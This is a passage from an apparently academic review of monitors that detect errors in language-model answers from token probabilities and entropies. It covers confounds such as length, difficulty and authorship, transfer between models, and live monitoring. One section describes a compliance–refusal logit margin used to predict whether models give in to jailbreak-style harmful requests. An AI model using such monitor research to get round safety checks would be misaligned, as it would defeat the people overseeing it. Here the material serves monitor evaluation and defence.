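Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, reduced the trajectory to one number per token:

$$c_t=-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\log p_t^{(k)},$$

where $p_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest probability at step $t$. This is essentially HALT's average log-probability with the sign reversed, so it rises when the model concentrates its probability on one token. It doesn't depend on which token the software draws.

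Their monitor, NeuralConf, is a small convolutional network that receives the last 2,048 of these values. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 128 answers, or traces, to each of 1,200 questions from GSM8K. It did the same for MATH, a set of competition problems, and for science and technology questions from MMLU. For each benchmark, the researchers trained NeuralConf on 600 questions and tested it on 300 others.

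NeuralConf had a higher AUROC than TailConf, which averages the same values, with either the last 4 values or the last 2,048 as input. Stretches of 64 values near the end of a trace generally separated correct from incorrect traces better than earlier stretches did. Liu and colleagues call the signal "content-agnostic" because NeuralConf never receives the question or the reasoning. It therefore has no direct access to meaning, but it could still use traits in the sense defined here.

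### Easy questions and good answers

The AUROCs in the NeuralConf paper appear to pool traces from all the test questions. A pooled AUROC can be high even if the monitor can't distinguish good answers from bad ones to the same question.

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. A monitor gives every answer to the easy question a low risk score and every answer to the hard question a high one. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, there is an 81% chance that the right one belongs to the easy question and the wrong one to the hard question. In another 18% of cases, both belong to the same question and their scores tie, which counts as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, although the AUROC within each question is 0.5.

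Even when the training and test questions are different, the monitor can learn what trajectories look like on hard questions and recognise the same pattern in the test questions. This helps to decide which questions a person should check, but not to choose between two answers to the same question.

Liu and colleagues also ran a test that depends on score differences between traces for the same question. They chose each answer by a vote over the 128 traces, weighting each vote by the trace's NeuralConf score. If all the traces for a question have the same score, the result is an ordinary majority vote. The table gives the number of test questions answered correctly out of 300, calculated from the reported accuracies. Bottom-10Conf scores a trace by its least confident stretches, and the percentages show what share of the traces, starting with the most confident, was included in the vote.

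| Voting method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 280 | 284 | 245 |
| TailConf, 90% of traces | 281 | 284 | 246 |
| TailConf, 10% of traces | 277 | 281 | 224 |
| Bottom-10Conf, 90% of traces | 281 | 284 | 244 |
| Bottom-10Conf, 10% of traces | 276 | 278 | 220 |
| NeuralConf, average of five training runs | 282.2 | 284.8 | 247.2 |

NeuralConf gets about two more questions right than majority voting on GSM8K and MMLU, and less than one more on MATH. It beats the best simple summary by about one question per benchmark. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. If each change to the winning answer were as likely to hurt as to help, two changes would both help a quarter of the time.

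Voting is also an insensitive test. If 70 traces give one answer and 58 give another, the 58 win only if their average score is more than 21% higher. The small gains are therefore compatible with either weak or fairly good ranking within questions. A separate AUROC for each question would measure that ranking directly, and 128 traces per question would be enough to calculate it, but the paper doesn't report one.

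How useful the signal is also depends on the language model. On ReClor's multiple-choice logic questions, NeuralConf's AUROC was modestly above chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and much higher with a 7-billion-parameter one.

### HALT and a classifier that receives the words

If trajectories contain information that the words don't, a probability monitor should be able to beat a text classifier trained on the same answers. Shapiro and colleagues tested this by training ModernBERT-base, a pretrained text model of the kind used in Lettuce, on HALT's training responses. The table gives the classifier's macro-F1 on HUB, followed by how many points each HALT version scored above it. A minus sign means the text classifier did better.

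| Cluster | Text classifier | HALT-L's lead | HALT-Q's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.600 | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| Data-to-text | 0.601 | +12.8 | +12.9 |
| Question answering | 0.710 | +3.1 | −2.2 |
| Summarisation | 0.596 | +7.3 | +11.2 |
| Algorithmic | 0.431 | +33.7 | −10.4 |
| Code generation | 0.462 | +1.5 | −6.5 |
| Commonsense | 0.534 | +3.3 | −12.1 |
| Mathematical | 0.541 | +18.6 | +8.8 |
| Symbolic | 0.586 | +6.8 | −8.8 |
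| World knowledge | 0.528 | +24.1 | +5.7 |
| All answers pooled | 0.619 | +5.1 | +0.8 |

The HALT paper concludes that the log-probability signal is better than surface text for every capability. This holds for HALT-L, although its leads on chat and code are negligible. HALT-Q, which uses probabilities from Qwen, does worse than the text classifier in six of the ten clusters but does about as well overall.

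The two kinds of detector also differ in the size of the language model that processes the text, although the paper treats the form of the input as the only difference. Llama 3.1 8B computes each probability in HALT-L's input by processing the prompt and all the preceding text with eight billion parameters, while the text classifier has about 150 million. HALT-L could perform better because Llama has encoded more knowledge, even if probabilities are less informative about an answer than its words.

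### Words and probabilities together

*Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) introduced LARS, an earlier system that gave one network both the words and their probabilities, because the same probability can mean different things for different words. For example, Llama 2 7B answered trivia questions about dates and about people with similar accuracy, but it gave the dates higher probabilities. A word such as "might" can also have a high probability while expressing doubt about the name that follows it.

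LARS is a version of RoBERTa, a pretrained text model with 125 million parameters. It receives the question and then the answer, with each answer token followed by a code for its probability. The code is a vector. The researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and give each interval its own block of entries in the vector. With eight intervals and 768 entries, for example, a probability in the third interval would switch on that interval's block, entries 193 to 288.

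They tested the effect of each input on Llama 2 7B's answers to TriviaQA.

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean log-probability, no training | 0.697 |
| Probabilities only | 0.721 |
| Words only | 0.750 |
| Words and probabilities | 0.851 |

Using both inputs scores ten points higher than using the words alone, so each input contains information about errors that the network given the other input couldn't extract. The results don't show which input is more informative, because the words went to a pretrained RoBERTa, while the probabilities went to a plain network with two hidden layers. The probabilities also covered only the tokens in the text, not their alternatives.

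A text classifier can reach 0.750 without knowing the right answers, by learning which kinds of question Llama tends to get wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also found that text outperformed probabilities on long reasoning traces, by about three points. Of the comparisons so far, only HALT-L's favours probabilities, and it relies heavily on text by other writers.

### Who wrote HaluEval's wrong answers

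In teacher-forced data, a low probability can reflect who wrote the text instead of doubt about a claim. This could affect most of HALT's training data, because 45,241 of its 60,008 responses come from HaluEval.

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) took right answers from existing datasets of questions, dialogues and news summaries, and used ChatGPT to write wrong ones. For each example, ChatGPT was given the right answer and some background, and told to write something plausible but false. It did this under two prompting schemes and then picked the more convincing result. One example in its instructions pairs the right answer "U.S. Highway 60" with the wrong answer "U.S. Highway 70".

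The right and wrong answers in these parts of HaluEval therefore have different authors. The HALT paper lists HaluEval among its sources of human and crowd-sourced labels, but Li and colleagues used human annotators only for a separate set of 5,000 ChatGPT responses that is not in HUB. HUB also lists 13,406 wrong answers to HaluEval questions, although the original has 10,000, and the HALT paper doesn't explain the difference.

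A classifier needs almost no knowledge to tell the two groups apart. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.966 for one that uses only which words occur in the answer. In 2023, Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge whether answers in the question-answering part were hallucinated, and it was right only 62.6% of the time.

Length alone separates many of the right answers from the wrong ones. Li and colleagues limited ChatGPT to about five words more than the right answer, which is a large difference when the right answer is a single name. *Chainpoll* (2023) gives average lengths of 66 characters for wrong answers and 14 for right ones. Flagging every answer of 25 characters or more would catch about 95% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flag about 10% of the right ones.

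These differences probably explain why Quevedo and colleagues' four probability features did so well on HaluEval without the question or source. The same differences may also have weakened the text classifier in HALT's comparison. Three quarters of its training data rewarded it for recognising ChatGPT's wording, which helps little with mathematics or data-to-text. Its best result was on question answering, where half the test answers come from HaluEval. If the training data did weaken the classifier, the comparison understates how well a text classifier could do with better data.

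Authorship can't explain all of HALT's performance, however. HALT-L did well on the reasoning clusters, which contained no HaluEval data. It also did well on SQuAD in the free-generation tests, where Llama wrote both the right and the wrong answers. But it scored much lower on the other four datasets in those tests, and those scores are a better guide to how well it detects errors when the author is always the same.

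The main tests of most other monitors, including LOS-Net, ShED-HD, WEPR and NeuralConf, used answers that the scoring model wrote itself. The right and wrong answers in those tests therefore have the same author, but they can still differ in length and in the difficulty of the question.

### Length in natural and matched answers

Wrong answers also tend to be longer when the model wasn't asked to produce them. *The Illusion of Progress* finds this in ordinary model answers labelled by a model judge, and finds that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds that wrong answers were longer in nearly all the reasoning models it covers. The pattern held well below the maximum length, so truncated answers can't be the only cause.

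Trace length is a legitimate warning sign if it also predicts errors in practice, but counting tokens is easy, so a monitor should do better than a token count. The NeuralConf paper doesn't compare its monitor with a length-only baseline. The network ignores padding when pooling, but its input can still reveal length because the series for a 900-token trace includes the opening of the reasoning, while the series for a 9,000-token trace starts near the end. In an analysis limited to traces of at least 2,048 tokens, NeuralConf's internal representation still separated correct from incorrect traces better than the raw series did. This restriction removes the most obvious length cue, but 3,000-token and 20,000-token traces may still end differently.

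Shapiro and colleagues tested length, which had an AUROC of only 0.56 on HUB. HALT-L's scores also separated right from wrong answers at every length they examined, which is good evidence that HALT-L does more than measure length. The 0.56 may understate how useful length is, because HUB mixes many datasets.

| Dataset | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 words | 20 words |
| B | 40 words | 30 words |

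In this invented case, longer answers are riskier in dataset A and safer in dataset B. The pooled AUROC of length is 0.5, yet a monitor could classify every answer correctly from length alone by flagging those with 20 or 30 words. A stronger control would measure the AUROC of length within each source dataset, or train a small network on length and dataset together.

Pairing answers to the same question doesn't remove the problem either. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of right and wrong answers about companies' financial filings. The two answers in each pair share a question and source text. The wrong answers averaged 76.5 words and the right ones 35.0. The shortest wrong answer had 28 words and the median right answer had 25, so more than half of the right answers were shorter than every wrong one.

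Gabriel and Wang tested whether their confidence score, which is based on the first token of the answer that carries content, only measures answer length. The score's correlations with length ranged from −0.11 to −0.25. They then removed the linear effect of correctness from both the score and the length. This left almost no correlation on PopQA, a set of short factual questions (−0.02 to −0.04), but a weak one on TriviaQA for two of the three models (−0.17 and −0.18). A score that only measured length would have kept a correlation close to 1 or −1.

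### Memorised books and machine authors

The probabilities can reveal other traits just as clearly. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LOS-Net to detect whether a language model had seen a text during its own training. In the BookMIA dataset, the seen excerpts come from books that OpenAI models had memorised or that were in other models' training data, and the unseen excerpts come from books released after 2023. No book had excerpts in both the training and test sets, so LOS-Net couldn't succeed by recognising individual books.

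The table gives AUROCs for four language models. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens. The reference method compares the language model's perplexity with that of a similar but separate model. "Text tokens only" is a transformer that doesn't receive the alternatives' probabilities.

| Method | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B | Llama 13B | Llama 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
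| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Text tokens only | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| LOS-Net | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

LOS-Net's AUROCs are higher here than on most of its hallucination tests, and including the probabilities of alternative tokens improves them more, by 8 to 16 points. But some of the signal could come from a book's date rather than from memorisation, because newer books can differ from older ones in names, topics and style. Either way, LOS-Net is detecting a property of the text that is unrelated to whether its claims are true.

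A hallucination monitor could use the same signal. The correct summaries in HaluEval come from a public collection of news stories. If Llama saw those summaries in training, it would assign unusually high probabilities to them but not to ChatGPT's newly written versions.

Token probabilities can also reveal that a machine wrote a text. Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe two detectors, LLMDet and Ghostbuster, which feed perplexities or token probabilities to a classifier. SeqXGPT (2023) also detects machine-written text.

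Token probabilities also differ from one language model to another. In Itkin's analysis of RAGTruth, about two thirds of the entropy gap between hallucinated and correct text disappeared when the same model wrote both. The gap in a score for whether the text contradicts its source instead grew, from 0.002 across models to 0.052 within one model. The same-model comparison covers only 69 queries, but it is the closest these studies come to a test with matched authors. It suggests that entropy responds to errors, though much less than the raw gap implies.

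### A margin that keeps the words

HALT, LOS-Net and NeuralConf all discard the identity of the candidate words. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, kept it for two short lists of English words and phrases. One list signals compliance with a request, with entries such as "Sure", and the other signals refusal, with entries such as "Sorry". Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, computes a margin at each step:

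$$S_t=\mu_{\text{comply}}(t)-\mu_{\text{refuse}}(t),$$

where each $\mu$ is the average of the ten highest logits, the raw values behind the probabilities, among the tokens from that list.

Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.3 for one request, and the reverse for another. If it writes the more likely word each time, HALT receives identical numbers in both cases. The margin, all else being equal, is positive in the first case and negative in the second. Calculating the margin requires the logits of specific words that may not appear in the usual top 20 log-probabilities.

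The margin therefore captures a little of the meaning of what the model might write, namely whether it leans towards compliance or refusal. Park and colleagues applied it to 720 responses from four models to harmful requests worded in ways meant to get round the models' safety training. The time at which the margin first favoured refusal predicted whether the model would comply with an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.748 for a baseline that used refusal keywords.

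These figures pool twelve combinations of model and attack method. Within the combinations, the average AUROC was 0.679 for the margin and 0.702 for the keywords. As in the example of easy and hard questions, part of the pooled result comes from differences between groups, which here put the margin ahead of the keywords.

The margin also responds to the format of the request. An early-stopping rule based on the margin never interrupted ordinary harmless requests, but it interrupted 46% of harmless requests written in the style of an attack. When Park and colleagues added a condition based on the margin before the first word, the share fell to 12.6%. A monitor that keeps the identity of words has some access to meaning, but other features of the text can still influence its results.

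### A test with matched pairs

A better test of what a monitor responds to would compare right and wrong answers that share their question, length and author:

1. Choose questions that one language model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and sample many answers to each with the same settings.
2. Label the answers with a rule that doesn't depend on length, such as whether the final number is correct.
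3. Pair each wrong answer with a right answer to the same question that has nearly the same number of tokens.
4. Count how often the monitor gives the wrong answer the higher risk score.

Guessing would be right for 50% of the pairs. With one pair from each of 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. NeuralConf's data, which has 128 traces per question from a single model, would already suit this test.

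If an existing monitor scored near 50%, its earlier success would have come mostly from question difficulty or other traits. A new monitor trained on matched pairs might still do better, because it could not rely on those shortcuts in training, so researchers should test both monitors.

A score well above 50% would show that the monitor responds to something in the individual answer. Also matching the pairs on mean and minimum log-probability would test whether it responds to more than overall confidence. If the monitor still picked out the wrong answers, it would be using more than those two summaries. Repeating the test with a monitor trained on shuffled trajectories would then show how much of the remaining above-chance accuracy depends on order.

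Another way to control length is to edit a text as little as possible. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* uses FACTOR and VitaminC for this reason, since each wrong option is a minimal edit of the right one. But if only the false texts contain edits, a monitor might detect the edit instead of the falsehood, so the true texts need edits too. For example, an editor could change "Canberra is south of Sydney" into the true sentence "Canberra is south of Brisbane" and the false sentence "Canberra is south of Hobart". A monitor that flags both equally is responding to the unexpected word.

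These pairs would leave out questions that the model always gets wrong, because those questions provide no right answer to match. Some of the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues studied could be among them. Researchers could test such cases by changing the model's confidence while the truth stays fixed. For example, they could ask for Australia's capital after giving the model a document that says it is Sydney. The model would probably give "Sydney" a higher probability than before, though the answer would still be false. If the monitor's risk score fell, it would be following the model's confidence rather than the truth of the claim.

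## Transfer to other models and datasets

Testing a monitor on answers from a different language model or about a different subject gives evidence, but not proof, of whether it has learned a general sign of error. If it has, it should still work. If it has learned patterns specific to one model or dataset, its score should fall towards chance. However, wrong answers are longer than right ones in many datasets, so a monitor that only measured length could also transfer well. A monitor that had learned a general sign of error could still fail for a trivial reason, such as a decision threshold that suits only the original model.

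### HALT on another model's probabilities

Shapiro and colleagues swapped the inputs of their two monitors. They had trained HALT-L on Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities, but here they tested it on the probabilities that Qwen 2.5 7B assigned to the HUB test responses. They tested HALT-Q on Llama's probabilities for the same responses. The table gives macro-F1.

| Source of the probabilities | HALT-L (trained on Llama) | HALT-Q (trained on Qwen) |
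|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.670 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.540 | 0.627 |

HALT-L drops from 0.670 on Llama to 0.540 on Qwen, and HALT-Q drops from 0.627 on Qwen to 0.51 on Llama, while random verdicts in the right proportions score 0.507. Comparing the two monitors on the same model's output is fairer, because even HALT-Q, which was trained on Qwen's probabilities, scores only 0.627 on them. On Qwen, HALT-L's lead over random verdicts is about 28% of HALT-Q's. On Llama, HALT-Q's lead is about 2% of HALT-L's, which is too small to distinguish from guessing on 8,114 answers.

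Because HUB uses teacher forcing, the swap changes only the scoring model and leaves the responses, their authors and their labels the same. A monitor that mainly measured response length should have lost little, since both models split a text into roughly the same number of tokens. The collapse is therefore further evidence that HALT responds to the probabilities, but what it learned about them is largely specific to one model.

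Macro-F1 can fall because a monitor has lost ranking ability or because its threshold doesn't suit the new probabilities. Shapiro and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the swapped monitors, so it is unclear how much ranking ability the monitors lost.

They also succeeded with eight language models, but they trained a new monitor for each one, so this shows that the training method transfers, but not that a trained monitor does. The paper describes the models as eight families, but they belong to three: SmolLM, Llama and Qwen. The method needed little adjustment. Six of the monitors used HALT-L's settings unchanged, and a brief search for better settings raised HALT-Q's score by three points. Even with a model as small as SmolLM 360M, a monitor trained on its probabilities reached a macro-F1 of 0.593, higher than either swapped monitor reached on a model about twenty times as large.

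Retraining takes 10 to 25 minutes on one graphics processor. With teacher forcing, the same 60,000 labelled responses can be used for every model. If a hosted service returns probabilities only for text its own model writes, retraining would also require collecting and labelling new responses, which would take far more work than the training itself.

### LOS-Net before and after fine-tuning

Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that, without retraining, LOS-Net transferred to some extent between language models and between datasets, but not well enough to beat simple probability scores at detecting hallucinations. They then trained it for ten more epochs, or passes through the training data, on labelled answers from the new model or dataset, which took less than a minute. Ordinary training took 300 or more epochs.

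Three language models and three datasets allowed 18 transfers to a new model and 18 to a new dataset. In each group of 18, the fine-tuned monitor beat a LOS-Net trained from scratch for ten epochs in 16 cases and beat the best untrained score in 15. On the IMDB film reviews, a monitor moved from Llama 3 to Mistral beat the best untrained score by about 27 AUROC points.

Much of that lead probably comes from the new labels, which the untrained scores don't use. A LOS-Net trained from scratch on Mistral's IMDB answers leads by about 32 points. The comparison with training from scratch is better evidence of transfer, but it shows only that the old weights give the monitor a head start. Those weights might encode something as general as how to summarise a sorted list of probabilities. To test this, researchers could fine-tune a LOS-Net whose earlier training had nothing to do with errors, such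 as one that detects memorised books. If it had the same head start, the head start wouldn't come from a shared sign of error.

Detecting memorised books transferred much better. On BookMIA, LOS-Net was moved between Pythia and Llama models without fine-tuning. In 10 of 12 cases it still beat every method that doesn't need a second language model, and in three cases it also beat the methods that do. The later conference paper, *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026), describes LOS-Net's generalisation across models as strong and suggests copyright detection as a use. That description fits the result for books better than the one for hallucinations.

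The book test is easier in one respect, because the excerpts and their labels are the same for every language model. A monitor that had learned to recognise newer books would therefore also transfer. In the hallucination tests, each language model writes its own answers and makes its own mistakes.

Training on several language models at once might produce a less specialised monitor. *Beyond Token Probes* (2025) reports that this substantially helped ACT-ViT, a monitor that uses hidden activations instead of probabilities. ACT-ViT worked well on new datasets without retraining, but it too was fine-tuned for new language models.

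### New writers, one scoring model

Itkin trained the monitor on RAGTruth responses from five of the six language models and tested it on responses from the sixth, using TinyLlama's token probabilities throughout. The average token-level AUROC was 0.808, compared with 0.840 when the training data included all six models. AUROC was lowest when GPT-4 was held out, at 0.781, and highest for Llama 2 70B, at 0.829. The monitor may have done better on Llama 2 70B because two smaller Llama 2 models remained in the training data.

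The drop of 3.2 points may overstate the loss. The 0.840 score pools all six writers, so a monitor can score higher by recognising the writers that hallucinate more, which doesn't help when all the responses come from one writer. In a separate comparison on single writers, the same features gave 0.770 for Llama 2 7B and 0.833 for Mistral 7B, and the held-out average lies between them.

This result doesn't contradict HALT's failure. HALT received probabilities from a new source, whereas TinyLlama's calibration, the relation between its probabilities and how often it is right, never changed. Only six of Itkin's 33 features come from token probabilities. Using one outside model is a practical way to monitor many writers, but its probabilities don't measure the writer's own uncertainty.

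### New subjects for the same model

Vathul and colleagues instead changed the questions and kept Llama 3.2 1B as both writer and scorer. The table gives macro-F1 on each test set when the training questions came from other datasets. The brackets show the change, in points, from training on the same dataset.

| Method | BioASQ | TriviaQA | Jeopardy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShED-HD | 0.651 (−4.5) | 0.668 (−2.6) | 0.679 (−0.1) |
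| Accuracy probe | 0.542 (−13.6) | 0.655 (−4.8) | 0.646 (−5.2) |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.519 (−8.6) | 0.622 (−2.3) | 0.586 (−7.0) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.607 (0) | 0.732 (0) | 0.684 (0) |

ShED-HD loses 2.4 points on average, and the accuracy probe loses 7.8. BioASQ is the hardest test because its biomedical questions differ most from those in the other datasets. Random guesses in the right proportions would score about 0.5 on BioASQ, so ShED-HD keeps roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing, while the accuracy probe keeps a quarter. The tiny loss on *Jeopardy!* is less surprising because it and TriviaQA are both general-knowledge quizzes.

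The table supports the conclusion that entropy depends less on subject than one hidden state does. Vathul and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that ShED-HD has found fundamental sequential patterns of hallucination. A hidden state contains a lot of information about the topic, so a probe can easily learn a rule that works only for trivia. ShED-HD receives just one entropy value per token, so it has less opportunity to learn such a rule. The plain average of these values might transfer equally well, but Vathul and colleagues didn't test it.

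Much else also stayed the same, including the one-sentence answers, the labelling method and, roughly, the share of wrong answers. Vathul and colleagues suggest that the patterns may hold for other language models, but acknowledge that they tested only one. HALT's failed swap is a reason to doubt that the patterns would hold.

Some hidden-state probes do transfer. Srey (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, reports that probes trained on benchmarks carried over "reasonably well" to open-ended factual writing.

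### HALT on new kinds of task

HALT's six held-out clusters are a harder test, since they change the task as well as the subject. Averaging the cluster scores separately for familiar and new tasks gives:

| Monitor | Four clusters in training | Six held-out clusters |
|---|---|---|
| HALT-L | 0.685 | 0.660 |
| HALT-Q | 0.678 | 0.475 |

HALT-L and HALT-Q perform almost equally on familiar tasks, but on new tasks HALT-L loses 2.5 points and HALT-Q loses 20, although both were trained on the same responses. Either errors show up more uniformly across tasks in Llama's probabilities, or HALT-L's settings suited the new tasks better.

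The settings could matter because Shapiro and colleagues searched most thoroughly for HALT-L and judged the candidates on validation data that included all six held-out clusters. Those clusters contributed 1,109 of the 7,342 validation answers, or 15%. That is probably too few to determine the shared threshold, but a search over many settings can still favour those that happen to work on reasoning tasks. Repeating the search with only the four training clusters in validation would measure this effect.

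HALT-L scored only 0.477 on the test problems from MBPP, a programming dataset, even though the validation data included 164 answers to programming problems from HumanEval. The HumanEval answers averaged 159 words and the MBPP answers 40, so even two datasets in the same cluster can differ a great deal.

### From RAGTruth to PsiloQA and back

Itkin also transferred monitors between RAGTruth and the English part of PsiloQA, a question-answering dataset with responses from 11 language models. All the probabilities again came from TinyLlama. The table gives token-level AUROCs.

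| Model | Trained and tested on RAGTruth | PsiloQA to RAGTruth | RAGTruth to PsiloQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.730 | 0.692 | 0.618 |
| Transformer | 0.819 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Bidirectional GRU | 0.840 | 0.744 | 0.634 |

The GRU transfers best in both directions between RAGTruth and PsiloQA, but it loses much of its lead over logistic regression. On RAGTruth, the lead shrinks from 11.0 points to 5.2 when the training data come from PsiloQA. On PsiloQA, the lead is only 1.6 points after training on RAGTruth. So roughly half or more of the GRU's gain from context seems to be specific to the dataset.

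The labels themselves suggest a reason. Annotators marked 53% of PsiloQA's tokens as hallucinated but only 5.6% of RAGTruth's. In a two-state Markov chain like the one Itkin fitted to RAGTruth, the long-run share of hallucinated tokens is

$$\pi=\frac{a}{a+b},$$

where $a$ is the chance that a hallucinated passage starts after a correct token and $b$ is the chance that a passage ends after a hallucinated one. RAGTruth has an $a$ of 0.006 and a $b$ of 0.098. To reach 53% with the same $b$, $a$ would have to be about 0.11, 18 times as high. With the same $a$, the average passage would have to last nearly 190 tokens instead of ten. Either way, a network that has learned how often errors start and how long they last in one dataset has learned the wrong habits for the other.

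Itkin attributes the better transfer from PsiloQA to its dense annotation. PsiloQA has a third as many training responses as RAGTruth (4,250 against 12,826) but, by Itkin's estimate, about three times as many hallucinated tokens. That estimate follows from the response counts and percentages only if responses in the two datasets are about equally long. The two transfer directions also use different test sets, and without a score for a monitor trained and tested on PsiloQA, it is unclear whether 0.634 reflects poor transfer or a hard dataset. Training on two equally large samples of RAGTruth, one with many hallucinated tokens and one with few, would test the role of density more directly.

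### Different calibration or different temporal patterns

Shapiro and colleagues attribute HALT's failed swap to differences in calibration profiles, which they define to include the temporal patterns around errors. If Qwen differs only in its scale of confidence, converting its numbers should repair the monitor, but conversion won't help if its uncertainty rises and falls at different points around an error.

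The paper illustrates the calibration idea with a formula in which each model passes a token's true probability $p_*$ through its own curve, $p_\theta=b_\theta(p_*)$, but offers this only as an intuition and doesn't measure it. Even a simple change of temperature doesn't fit the formula. At temperature 0.5, a token with probability 0.5 stays at 0.5 if there is one equally likely alternative, but rises to 0.67 if there are two alternatives with probability 0.25 each. The result depends on the whole distribution, so no single curve can describe it.

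HALT already cancels part of such a change because its first layer rescales the 25 inputs at each token to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Changing the temperature multiplies all the log-probabilities at a step by the same factor and shifts them by the same amount, and this kind of rescaling removes both effects. The table shows the rescaling applied only to the log-probabilities of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne.

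| | Original model | Same model at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 |
| Log-probabilities after rescaling | 1.12, 0.18, −1.31 | 1.12, 0.18, −1.31 |
| Entropy | 0.90 | 0.59 |

HALT's three entropy features don't cancel in this way, and they share the rescaling with the log-probabilities, so the monitor isn't fully protected. But if calibration explains the failure, the difference between Llama and Qwen probably involves more than a single overall temperature, or acts mainly through the entropies.

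An experiment could repair the swapped monitor one step at a time:

| Repair | Cause that it would remove |
|---|---|
| Choose a new threshold | A shift in all the risk scores |
| Also convert each input to Llama's scale | Different calibration of single inputs |
| Also retrain the network | Any remaining difference, including temporal patterns |

For the second step, researchers would run the same unlabelled responses through both models and match the distributions of each input. If Llama's entropy exceeds 1.2 at 10% of tokens and Qwen's exceeds 0.8 at 10%, a Qwen entropy of 0.8 becomes 1.2. This preserves the order of the values, so every peak stays at the same token. A large recovery in AUROC at this step would suggest that calibration contributed to the drop.

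Little recovery could mean that temporal patterns differ between the models, that the models combine their inputs differently at single tokens, or both. A monitor trained on shuffled trajectories, which can't learn temporal patterns, could separate these explanations. If it lost as much performance as HALT in the same swap, after the same conversion, different temporal patterns would be an unlikely main cause. If it lost much less, the failure to transfer would come from HALT's use of token order.

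## Monitors run during generation

Most of the monitors described above score finished answers. A monitor can also run while the language model is writing, so that software can stop a failing answer, rewrite part of it or give the model more information. Such a monitor has only the text written so far and must repeatedly decide whether to act.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor checks an answer 100 times, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

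$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

To keep that chance at 5%, the rate per check would have to be about 0.05%.

In practice, neighbouring checks share many tokens, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. The average is still one false alarm per answer, but if every burst contains at least five, at most a fifth of answers have a false alarm.

Developers can account for repeated checks by basing the threshold on whole answers. They run the monitor on correct answers, record the highest risk score in each, and choose a threshold that only 5% of those scores exceed. About 5% of correct answers will then trigger a false alarm, no matter how many times the monitor checks each one, provided new answers resemble the old ones in length and difficulty.

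The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what an alarm triggers. Regenerating one token takes a little extra computation, but rewriting a passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### The cost of reading forwards only

Shapiro and colleagues and Itkin both trained one-way versions of their networks, which gives some idea of what a monitor loses without later text.

| Monitor | Measure | Both directions | Forwards only | Guessing |
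|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | Macro-F1 per response | 0.670 | 0.600 | 0.507 |
| Itkin's GRU | AUROC per token | 0.840 | 0.802 | 0.5 |

HALT loses 43% of its lead over guessing when it reads the response only forwards, and Itkin's GRU loses 11%. A live monitor would probably lose more, because the one-way HALT still classified complete responses. Some of Itkin's features also require later text, since a sentence must be finished before it can be scored for whether it contradicts the source. Both papers leave live detection to future work.

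A two-way network can avoid some of the loss by rereading everything written so far at each check. For a 4,000-token answer checked every 32 tokens, that takes about 250,000 steps per direction instead of 4,000, which is feasible for a small network. A network used this way should have unfinished answers in its training data.

A monitor that marks individual tokens can also wait briefly before judging each one. Itkin's convolutional network, which uses only nearby tokens on both sides, scored slightly higher than the forward GRU. Later text doesn't always help. At the commitment points that Thoria and colleagues identified, the beginning of a trace predicted failure slightly better than the whole trace did.

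### UT-ACA and long documents

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UT-ACA*, use a monitor to decide how much of a very long document a language model should consult for each token. Their system divides the document into blocks, usually of 16 tokens, and retrieves only the most relevant ones. It then works as follows:

1. The model writes a tentative token using the current number of blocks.
2. The monitor receives the gap between the two highest logits and an embedding, a list of numbers from the model's final layer that represents the token's meaning in context.
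3. Two small networks convert these inputs to vectors of the same length and add them. An LSTM combines the result with its memory of earlier tokens.
4. The monitor gives probabilities for three classes: "correct", "unknown" (the model states that it lacks the information) and "hallucination".
5. If "unknown" or "hallucination" is more likely than "correct", the software discards the token, retrieves the maximum number of blocks and has the model write the token again.
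6. Otherwise it keeps the token and reduces the number of blocks for the next one.

The logit gap is the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities, so it is 0.69 when Canberra has probability 0.6 and Sydney has 0.3. UT-ACA isn't a pure trajectory monitor, because the embedding carries information about content. "Unknown" has its own class because models often state with high confidence that an answer is unknown, and the gap alone would make these statements look like correct answers.

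Zhou and colleagues trained the monitor on 10,000 short biographies of invented people. GPT-OSS-120B labelled each token by comparing it with the known facts, and people checked the labels. In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B had to find six facts about each of 100 people in biographies padded with Wikipedia articles to an average of 252,000 tokens. The table shows the effect of removing parts of the monitor.

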